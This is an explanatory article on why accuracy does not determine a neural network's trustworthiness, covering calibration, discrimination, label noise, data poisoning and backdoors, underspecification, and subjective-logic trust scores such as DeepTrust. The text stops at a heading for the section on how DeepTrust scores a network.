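# Accuracy and trustworthiness in neural networks, and the effect of unreliable training data

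## What accuracy measures, what trust measures add, and how training data can be unreliable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on examples. A network that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier, and people usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it does not show whether a user can rely on a given prediction. Researchers have devised other figures, called trust measures, for that purpose.

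A network can have high accuracy and still make unreliable predictions. In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) trained a network to read handwritten digits after adding a small patch to the corner of some training images and flipping the labels of the patched 6s and 9s. The network read 97.6% of clean 6s correctly but only 1.0% of patched 6s, so testing it only on ordinary digits would have missed the problem.

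### Training and testing a classifier

The digits came from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each training example pairs an input $x$, here the pixel values, with a label $y$, the digit that somebody recorded for that image. The network takes $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

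A survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, sets out the training procedure in its standard form. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how far it lies from the label, and training looks for parameters $\Theta$ that make the average penalty over all $N$ examples small:

$$R(\Theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(f(x_i;\Theta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

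In practice, the procedure takes a small batch of examples, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. The formula uses each image's label, not its true class, so if a picture of a 4 is labelled 9, training pushes the network towards 9 just as it would for a real 9.

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is poor evidence of how it will perform on new inputs. Developers therefore hold back a test set that plays no part in training. For example, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, divided 223,228 chest X-rays into 178,684 for training, 22,263 for validation (choosing the model's settings) and 22,281 for the final test. Accuracy on a test set is a good estimate of future performance if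 future inputs resemble the test inputs and the test labels are right. The patched digits break the first condition. The second fails when the labels are wrong, and Ouattara and colleagues point out that a model may still score 95% accuracy on such a test set.

### What accuracy averages away

Even when both conditions hold, accuracy is a single average over all test cases. Bissoto and colleagues' X-ray model for detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, has an accuracy of 0.87. Its sensitivity, the share of actual cases it finds, is 0.47, so it misses more than half of them. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, is 0.94. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the test images show the condition, so a program that answered "no" to every image would have an accuracy of about 0.85 without detecting any cases.

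The average also hides differences between groups of patients. Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups, not defined in advance, by their visual features and the model's own predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups, partly because cardiomegaly was more common in some than in others (8% in one, 61% in another). But sensitivity, which does not depend on how common the condition is, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. One group, in which tubes and other support devices were frequent, had an accuracy of 0.91 but a sensitivity of only 0.15.

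Training can even favour this outcome. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) gives the example of lung cancer. If the aggressive types are rarer than the others, a learning algorithm may concentrate its errors on them because doing so raises overall accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether mistakes follow a pattern or how serious they are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Two agents that each fail one task in ten have the same accuracy, even if one always fails on the same recognisable kind of task and the other fails at random. The same is true if one agent's failures are formatting slips and the other's are deleted files.

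### Trust measures

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers that a well calibrated network gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks. To compute it, one runs the trained network on the test set, sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence (ten is typical), and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025):

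$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are right, so its accuracy is 0.85. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 are right, so its accuracy is also 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A lower ECE is better, and zero means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

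Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.9 means this happens nine times in ten, and assigning confidence at random would give 0.5. Medical papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model's output ranks sick patients above healthy ones, which is different from how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and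 0 if it is wrong.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. A classifier that gets 90% of sharp photographs right and 72% of blurred ones has a robustness to blur of 0.8. A robustness figure means little unless the change is specified. For the 6s in the digit experiment, robustness to the patch is about 0.01, but robustness to blur could be different.

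Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated the share of successful runs $\hat p_t$ for each task $t$, and averaged $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks. A task that an agent solves in all five runs or fails in all five contributes 1, while a task it solves in three of the five contributes 0.04. An agent that fails every task in every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score. An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so for classifiers it is more useful to compare networks trained from different random starting points.

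Computed trust scores combine opinions about the quality of the data with evidence gathered during training. They do this with subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1, and adds a base rate for use where evidence is missing. For example, a prediction might receive belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. In the system of Ouattara and colleagues, the opinion is about whether the prediction rests on reliable inputs and parameters. They state explicitly that it is not the probability that the prediction is correct, so it is easy to misread next to the other measures.

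These quantities measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. A network that is right 70% of the time and assigns confidence 0.7 to every answer has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Conversely, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but overstates the risk for all of them. The paper also cites a review of prediction models in which 63% reported discrimination and only 36% reported calibration, so readers often see only one of the two measures.

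In real systems too, one measure of trustworthiness can improve while another gets worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target probability of 1 for the labelled class with a slightly lower value, improved calibration but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, but discrimination on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration or discrimination either. Tao and colleagues compared 80 language models and found that GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B was less accurate but gave more reliable confidence. A claim that one network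 is "more trustworthy" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### Kinds of unreliable training data

Label noise means training examples that carry the wrong answer without anyone intending harm. It is common. Song and colleagues give a reported range of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels in real-world datasets. The simplest model of it is random, or symmetric, noise. Each label has the same chance $p$, the flip rate, of changing to a wrong class, and all wrong classes are equally likely. With $K$ classes, the probability that an example of true class $i$ ends up with label $j$ is

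$$P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if } j=i\\[2pt] \dfrac{p}{K-1} & \text{if } j\neq i\end{cases}$$

For ten digits and $p=0.1$, a 4 keeps its label 90% of the time and gets each of the other nine labels about 1.1% of the time.

Human labeling errors are rarely this uniform. Under class-dependent noise, some confusions are more likely than others. For example, an annotator is more likely to label a dog "cat" than "fish". A table with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label can describe this noise. Under input-dependent noise, the chance of error also varies between examples, so a dog in fog is more likely to be mislabeled than a clearly visible one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced this kind of noise by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers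 label the results. In one example, visual noise thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the gap at the top closes and the digit can plausibly be read as a 9. They also found that some popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on this noise after handling another kind at a similar rate, so the flip rate alone does not describe how bad a set of labels is.

Feature noise is error in the inputs. Photographs may be blurred or overexposed, and tables may have missing values, swapped entries or a column that mixes two units. The label may still be correct. Song and colleagues report that researchers generally consider label noise more harmful than feature noise, which makes sense because the label sets the direction of every correction in the training formula.

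Data can also mislead when each example is accurate, if the collection as a whole does not match the cases that matter. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUROC for distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. The drain is the treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The overall figure looked reassuring because the test set shared the training set's imbalance, with a drain present in about 80% of its pneumothorax cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that scans with drains also had better labels. In practice, different kinds of data fault often occur together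 in this way.

Poisoning is the deliberate kind. Somebody places training examples on purpose to change what a network learns. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides such attacks by their aim:

- Availability poisoning tries to spoil the model for all inputs. The crudest version is label flipping, where the attacker changes only labels, and it may take a large share of the data.
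- Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a small number of inputs that the attacker has picked.
- Backdoor poisoning plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a square of white pixels. The patched digits are an example.

Whether a drop in accuracy reveals a poisoning attack depends largely on the attack's aim. According to NIST, operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard performance metrics, since these drop sharply. A backdoor barely changes the model's behavior on inputs without the trigger, and an ordinary test set contains no triggers, so test accuracy stays almost the same. Checking the labels does not always help either, because in clean-label attacks the adversary cannot change labels and only adds or modifies training inputs.

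### Known to be wrong, or of unknown quality

A hospital might give each label in an archive of scans a 0.5 probability of being right because an audit found half the labels wrong, or because nobody has checked them. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Ouattara and colleagues separate them by counting evidence that data are wrong as disbelief, which they call distrust, and lack of evidence as uncertainty. These judgements can apply to a whole dataset (one class is too rare), to single examples (this label is wrong), or to parts of an input (the corner with the patch).

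The distinction affects how well experimental results apply in practice. A researcher who flips 10% of the labels in a clean dataset knows that $p=0.1$ and can usually say which labels are wrong. The owner of a real dataset seldom knows either, and has to estimate the fraction of wrong labels before applying any result about a given flip rate.

### Three questions

The relationship between accuracy and trust may well differ from one trust measure to the next. If networks with higher accuracy also did better on all of these measures, reporting accuracy would be enough for most purposes, and the disagreements described above would matter little.

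Bad training data can affect accuracy and trust measures differently. Wrong labels might lower accuracy without changing calibration, or harm calibration before accuracy, and a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, how many there are (depth) and how large they are (width). It may change how unreliable training data affects the network. Song and colleagues attribute deep networks' sensitivity to label noise to their very large number of parameters, which lets them fit an entire training set whatever share of its labels is wrong. A smaller network has less capacity both to memorise errors and to learn the task.

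## Mathematical reasons why accuracy does not determine trust

Short calculations can show that two networks with equal accuracy may differ widely on a trust measure. They can also predict the effect of long training or wrong labels on an idealised network's confidence. How closely real networks follow these predictions depends on assumptions that differ between arguments.

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

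Suppose that classifiers A, B and C answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 900 right. They differ only in confidence:

- A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90.
- B gives every answer a confidence of 0.99.
- C gives 800 answers a confidence of 1.0, and all of them are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.5, and half of them are right.

A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. B's ECE is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. C's confidence equals its accuracy in both of its groups of predictions, so its ECE is also 0. The Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.09 for A, 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098 for B, and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 for C.

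| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.94 |

(The AUROC column counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half.)

Only C's confidence helps a user find the errors. A user who rechecks C's 200 doubtful answers will find all 100 mistakes. Rechecking 200 answers from A or B would find only about 20, because their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this difference between A and C, but ECE is the same for both.

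The reason becomes clear when the Brier score is split into parts. Take a group $k$ of predictions that share the confidence $c_k$. Let $a_k$ be the group's accuracy and $w_k$ its share of all predictions. Its average score is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2+(1-a_k)c_k^2=(c_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k)$$

Adding up the groups, and writing $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

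*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this result to Murphy (1973). The version used here, which scores whether the top answer is right, comes from *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019). The calibration term squares the gaps, whereas ECE uses their absolute values. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across the groups. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to other scores and to more than two classes.

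Accuracy fixes only the last term, which is 0.09 for all three classifiers. Poor calibration adds 0.0081 for B, and resolution subtracts 0.04 for C. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 on a two-class task can have any ECE from 0 to 0.55 and any AUROC from 0 to 1. The worst case is a classifier that gives its right answers a confidence of 0.5 and its wrong ones 1.

Classifier A is easy to build from a real network. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with an accuracy of 85.14% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced all its confidences with one number, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, and tested it on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, but the Brier score, in a version that covers all the classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. They also tried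 temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw class scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. It lowered ECE only to 0.026 but improved the Brier score to 0.220. Neither change altered the network's answers, so accuracy stayed the same while ECE varied, and ECE was lowest when the confidences were least informative.

Other calibration measures have the same weakness. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always states the overall base rate scores at least as well on every previously known calibration measure as one who states each event's true probability.

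The decomposition is exact only if all predictions in a group have the same confidence. Real networks produce a continuous range of confidences, so the result depends somewhat on the bins. More importantly, the three classifiers prove only what is possible. The reason to expect a trained network to resemble B comes from the usual training procedure.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes, that probability depends on the margin $m$, the raw score of the labelled class minus the score of the other one:

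$$\text{probability}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \text{loss}=\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

The network classifies a training example correctly when $m$ is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches zero.

Suppose the network already gets every training example right. Doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles every margin, which changes no answers but lowers the loss on every training example. An example with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. At a margin of 4 these become 0.98 and 0.018, and at 8 they are 0.9997 and 0.0003. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights. If the network gets a test example wrong, the same doubling takes its margin from −2 to −4 to −8, and confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.88 to 0.9997 and the loss from 2.1 to 8.0.

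Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can perfectly separate a linear classifier's training examples, the size of the weights grows like $\log t$ after $t$ training steps, while the direction of the boundary converges. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the validation loss grows like $\log t$ if the final boundary gets even one validation example wrong.

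Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the error rate instead. That is good advice if only the answers matter, but the rising loss is a problem for a user who relies on the confidences. If training continued until every confidence was close to 1, ECE would approach the error rate, about 0.09 for this network.

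Label noise makes the problem worse. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers that have more parameters than training examples and are trained on Gaussian inputs with partly random labels. Their calibration error $\mathcal C$ is the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true probability for each input. This is stricter than ECE, and a classifier like A would generally fail it. They proved that $\mathcal C$ stays above a fixed positive value if training runs to convergence, but approaches zero as the data grow if training stops at the right time.

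By the same analysis, the error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most $2\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, so a $\mathcal C$ of 0.0004 guarantees an error rate within 4 percentage points of the best. Good calibration in this strict sense therefore implies good accuracy, but the converse does not hold.

The best time to stop training depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. Developers usually stop when the validation loss is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise between the two, which reached their lowest points at different times in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The paper recommends choosing the stopping point by refinement error and correcting calibration afterwards.

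These proofs cover linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues could extend theirs to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. Penalties on large weights stop the weights from growing indefinitely, because the penalized loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. The mathematics explains why long training tends to produce overconfidence, which researchers have often measured in real networks, but it does not predict how overconfident a network will be.

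### What wrong labels do to accuracy and confidence

Random label noise, also called uniform noise, can have the opposite effect on confidence. Suppose a network learns the noisy label frequencies exactly, with $K$ classes and flip rate $p$. For an input whose true class is clear, it gives that class a probability of $1-p$ and every other class $p/(K-1)$. The top answer is right as long as

$$1-p>\frac{p}{K-1},\quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p<\frac{K-1}{K}$$

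With ten classes and $p=0.3$, the true class gets probability 0.7 and each of the others gets 0.033. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data is 100%, but confidence is only 0.7, so ECE is 0.3. At $p=0.8$ the true class would still lead, with 0.2 against 0.089 for each of the others. It leads until $p$ reaches 0.9 for ten classes, or 0.5 for two. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the limit for 1,000 classes is 0.999.

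The argument also covers ambiguous inputs. If $m_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for some input, then its probability under the noisy labels is

$$\tilde m_k=(1-p)\,m_k+\frac{p}{K-1}\,(1-m_k)$$

At $K=10$ and $p=0.3$, true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.43 and 0.30, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) uses this preserved order to prove that a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, at any flip rate below the limit. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a result up to the same limit for loss functions whose values always add up to the same total over all $K$ possible labels, which those of cross-entropy do not. With such a loss, the network that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones, whether or not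 it can represent the label frequencies.

Noise in the test labels can hide all of this. If the test set has the same 30% noise, the network above appears to be right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7. Its owner would see mediocre accuracy and perfect calibration, although the network is in fact always right and underconfident. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, shows how to undo the distortion. If $\tilde A$ is the accuracy measured on noisy labels and $A$ is the true accuracy, then

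$$\tilde A=(1-p)A+\frac{p}{K-1}(1-A)$$

and one can solve for $A$. In the example, a measured accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.925. The correction can matter a lot. For one network that classified chest X-rays, Penso applied temperature scaling with held-out data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. This raised a version of ECE with equally filled bins from 4.6% to 11.8%, so the repair made calibration worse. With the correction, it fell to 1.5%. The method needs an estimate of $p$, however.

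#### If the network memorises the labels

The derivation assumes that the network averages over many similar examples. A large network can instead fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) tested this case in *Distributional Generalization*. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs as "animal" or "object", changed 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects, reproducing the noise in the training labels instead of giving cats their most frequent label, "animal". Other animals were largely unaffected.

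Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that such networks generally behave this way, and they proved it for a much simpler method that copies the label of the nearest training example. If the conjecture holds for the ten-class case with $p=0.3$, a memorising network would be right on about 70% of clean test images. They studied only the networks' answers, not their confidence, but the cross-entropy argument suggests that confidence would be close to 1. ECE would then be about 0.3, the same as for the network that learned the frequencies, even though that network would always be right and underconfident, while the memorising network would be overconfident and wrong on about 30% of images. The flip rate and ECE together are therefore not enough to determine accuracy.

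#### If the noise depends on the class or the input

The high limits also rely on the wrong labels spreading evenly over the other classes. If every mislabelled 4 is labelled 9, then 9 becomes the most common label for 4s once more than half of them are mislabelled. Oyen and colleagues show that the limit depends on the number of classes that receive the wrong labels. If the errors split equally among $s$ classes, the limit is $s/(s+1)$, however many classes there are in total.

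Much less label noise can change the network's prediction when the input is ambiguous. Suppose an image has a true probability of 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.4 of being a 9. If 20% of 4s are labelled 9 and all 9s are labelled correctly, the two-class formula in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the label 4 a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the network predicts 9.

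When noise depends on the input, the flip rate among similar examples is the one that matters. An overall rate of 10% could mean that 60% of the labels are wrong for one sixth of the inputs and none are wrong elsewhere. If those wrong labels agree, the network will be wrong on that whole sixth. A flip rate of $p$ concentrated in this way can make the network wrong on almost $2p$ of the inputs, even if all of them were originally clear.

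Oyen and colleagues confirmed the effect with a small network. Uniform noise did little damage until it neared the predicted limit, but noise aimed at the clearest examples of each class lowered accuracy significantly at rates of 10% and 20%. Mistakes on borderline examples did less harm because they moved a boundary that was already uncertain. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, and the kind of noise in a real dataset is usually unknown.

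### Failures on rare inputs

Accuracy can also stay high because a failure is rare. Let $f$ and $g$ be two networks that behave identically except on a set of inputs $R$, which makes up a fraction $q$ of the cases. The cases outside $R$ cancel, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)-\mathrm{Acc}(g)=q\,\bigl(\mathrm{Acc}_R(f)-\mathrm{Acc}_R(g)\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_R$ is accuracy within $R$. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so overall accuracy changes by at most $q$. If $g$ fails on every input in $R$ and $R$ is one case in a thousand, accuracy drops by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, a network with 95% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone, which is enough to hide the drop.

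Other measures share this limitation with accuracy. Nakkiran and Bansal use a general inequality which implies that the average of any per-case score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score for the top answer, also changes by at most $q$. By a similar calculation, ECE changes by at most $2q$. Replacing accuracy with a trust measure therefore does not help if both are computed on the same ordinary test set.

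If no member of $R$ is in the test set, the measured difference is exactly zero. For rare inputs that occur naturally, a larger test set eventually helps. An input type that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000, but less than a 0.005% chance of being absent from one of 100,000. A backdoor trigger invented by an attacker may never occur in ordinary data, in which case collecting more of that data doesn't help. After release, the attacker can put the trigger on as many inputs as they like, raising $q$ from nearly 0 to whatever they choose.

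The bound assumes that the two networks agree everywhere outside $R$. It does not establish whether training can produce networks that differ only inside $R$, though experiments with planted triggers show that training can come close. The bound is also not a reason to suspect any particular network.

### Networks that share a test score

Equally accurate networks can behave differently even when nobody has tampered with them. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same test performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates this with a model of an epidemic. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine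 only this rate. Setting $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ days fits the early data as well as $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ days, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so different parameter values can fit the same data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, networks with different random first layers have the same test error. Yet for any one of these networks, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the others. The proof covers networks that predict a number generated by a linear rule, and the shift is chosen to do the most damage, so the result shows a vulnerability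 rather than a typical outcome.

Their experiments used ordinary networks and more realistic changes. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. The copies that did best on the standard test were not reliably better on the pixelated images.

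Copies with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Whenever two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so two networks with 24% error can disagree on at most 48% of cases. The copies disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of a harder set that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration, a measure of trustworthiness, on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. Even together, accuracy and calibration on familiar data did not determine calibration on unfamiliar data.

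Underspecification differs from the case where the training data are misleading, as with the chest drains in the X-ray example. With misleading data, one would expect all networks trained on them to rely on the same misleading pattern. With underspecification, some copies may be fine and others not, and the standard test does not show which are which.

Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement between copies of a model. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 30 copies of a larger model with 86.2% accuracy, and these disagreed on only 6% of the standard images and 25% of the harder set. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that predictions were more stable from copy to copy when larger networks were more accurate, but that stability hardly changed when the extra size did not improve accuracy. Still, on images with altered contrast, accuracy varied about 20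 times as much across D'Amour and colleagues' larger models as it did on the standard test.

Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the networks that a procedure could return, so it probably understates their variety. It also cannot show which copy will fail under a change that nobody has tried. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check directly for each behaviour an application needs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest such test that can decide between two candidate models. Stress tests can expose a weakness to blur or a new camera because developers can anticipate those changes, but the tests are much less likely to expose a secret trigger.

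## Trust scores computed from data opinions and network layout: DeepTrust

Ordinary test sets can miss such failures, so another approach starts from the training data, on the grounds that a network trained on doubtful examples deserves less trust, however well it scores on a test. In *There Is Hope After All*, Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020) proposed DeepTrust, the first such method for networks with several layers. It computes a trust score from opinions about the training data, the network's architecture, and a count of how often the outputs matched the labels. The paper's main findings are that accuracy and trust need not go together and that some architectures keep more trust than others when the data are bad. Both findings depend heavily on the rules for combining opinions.

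### Opinions and evidence

Subjective logic is the work of Audun Jøsang, a Norwegian computer scientist. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, writes an opinion as $(b, d, u, a)$, for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate. The base rate is the probability that one would give to the statement without any evidence. An opinion reduces to a single number, the projected probability:

$$P=b+u\,a$$

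The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement. In Jøsang's example, the opinion (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9) has a projected probability of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76. An opinion with $u=1$ is vacuous, meaning there is no evidence, and its projected probability is the base rate. An opinion with $u=0$ is dogmatic and behaves like an ordinary probability.

Opinions can come from counts. If someone has made $r$ observations in favour of the statement and $s$ against it, then

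$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

$W$ is a prior weight, normally 2. With a base rate of 0.5, this is equivalent to starting with one imaginary positive observation and one imaginary negative one. A shopper who reads ten good and ten bad reports on a product has belief 0.455, disbelief 0.455 and uncertainty 0.091, while a shopper who has read nothing has uncertainty 1. Both have a projected probability of 0.5, though only the first shopper has evidence for it.

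### Multiplication and averaging fusion

Multiplication takes opinions about two different statements and gives an opinion that both are true. For statements $x$ and $y$, the rules are

$$b_{xy}=b_xb_y+\frac{(1-a_x)a_y\,b_xu_y+a_x(1-a_y)\,u_xb_y}{1-a_xa_y}$$

$$d_{xy}=d_x+d_y-d_xd_y,\qquad a_{xy}=a_xa_y$$

and uncertainty is whatever remains. The belief formula looks awkward, but its effect is simple. Substituting it into $b+ua$ shows that projected probabilities multiply, $P_{xy}=P_xP_y$, as they do for independent events. A product can therefore never have a higher projected probability than either of its factors. Disbelief can only grow, and repeated multiplication by an opinion with any disbelief drives it towards 1.

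Fusion combines the opinions of several sources about the same statement. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) explains the two main kinds with a pair of sensors that watch one process. If their observations are independent, it is natural to add the evidence, which is cumulative fusion. If the observations are dependent, one averages it. DeepTrust uses averaging fusion, which for sources $A$ and $B$ is

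$$b=\frac{b_Au_B+b_Bu_A}{u_A+u_B},\qquad u=\frac{2u_Au_B}{u_A+u_B}$$

This is the same as averaging the counts. If $A$ has made eight observations in favour and none against, and $B$ has made one in favour and two against, the averages are 4.5 in favour and 1 against, which give a fused opinion with belief 0.6, disbelief 0.13 and uncertainty 0.27. The source with more evidence has more influence, and a dogmatic opinion completely overrides one that contains any uncertainty.

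*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) points out that fusing many opinions two at a time can give different results depending on the order. Suppose three sources have made 8, 1 and 3 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 3.75, while starting with the last two gives 5. The average of all three is 4. A neuron may have hundreds of inputs, so DeepTrust uses a version of the fusion rule that handles them all at once.

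### How DeepTrust scores a network

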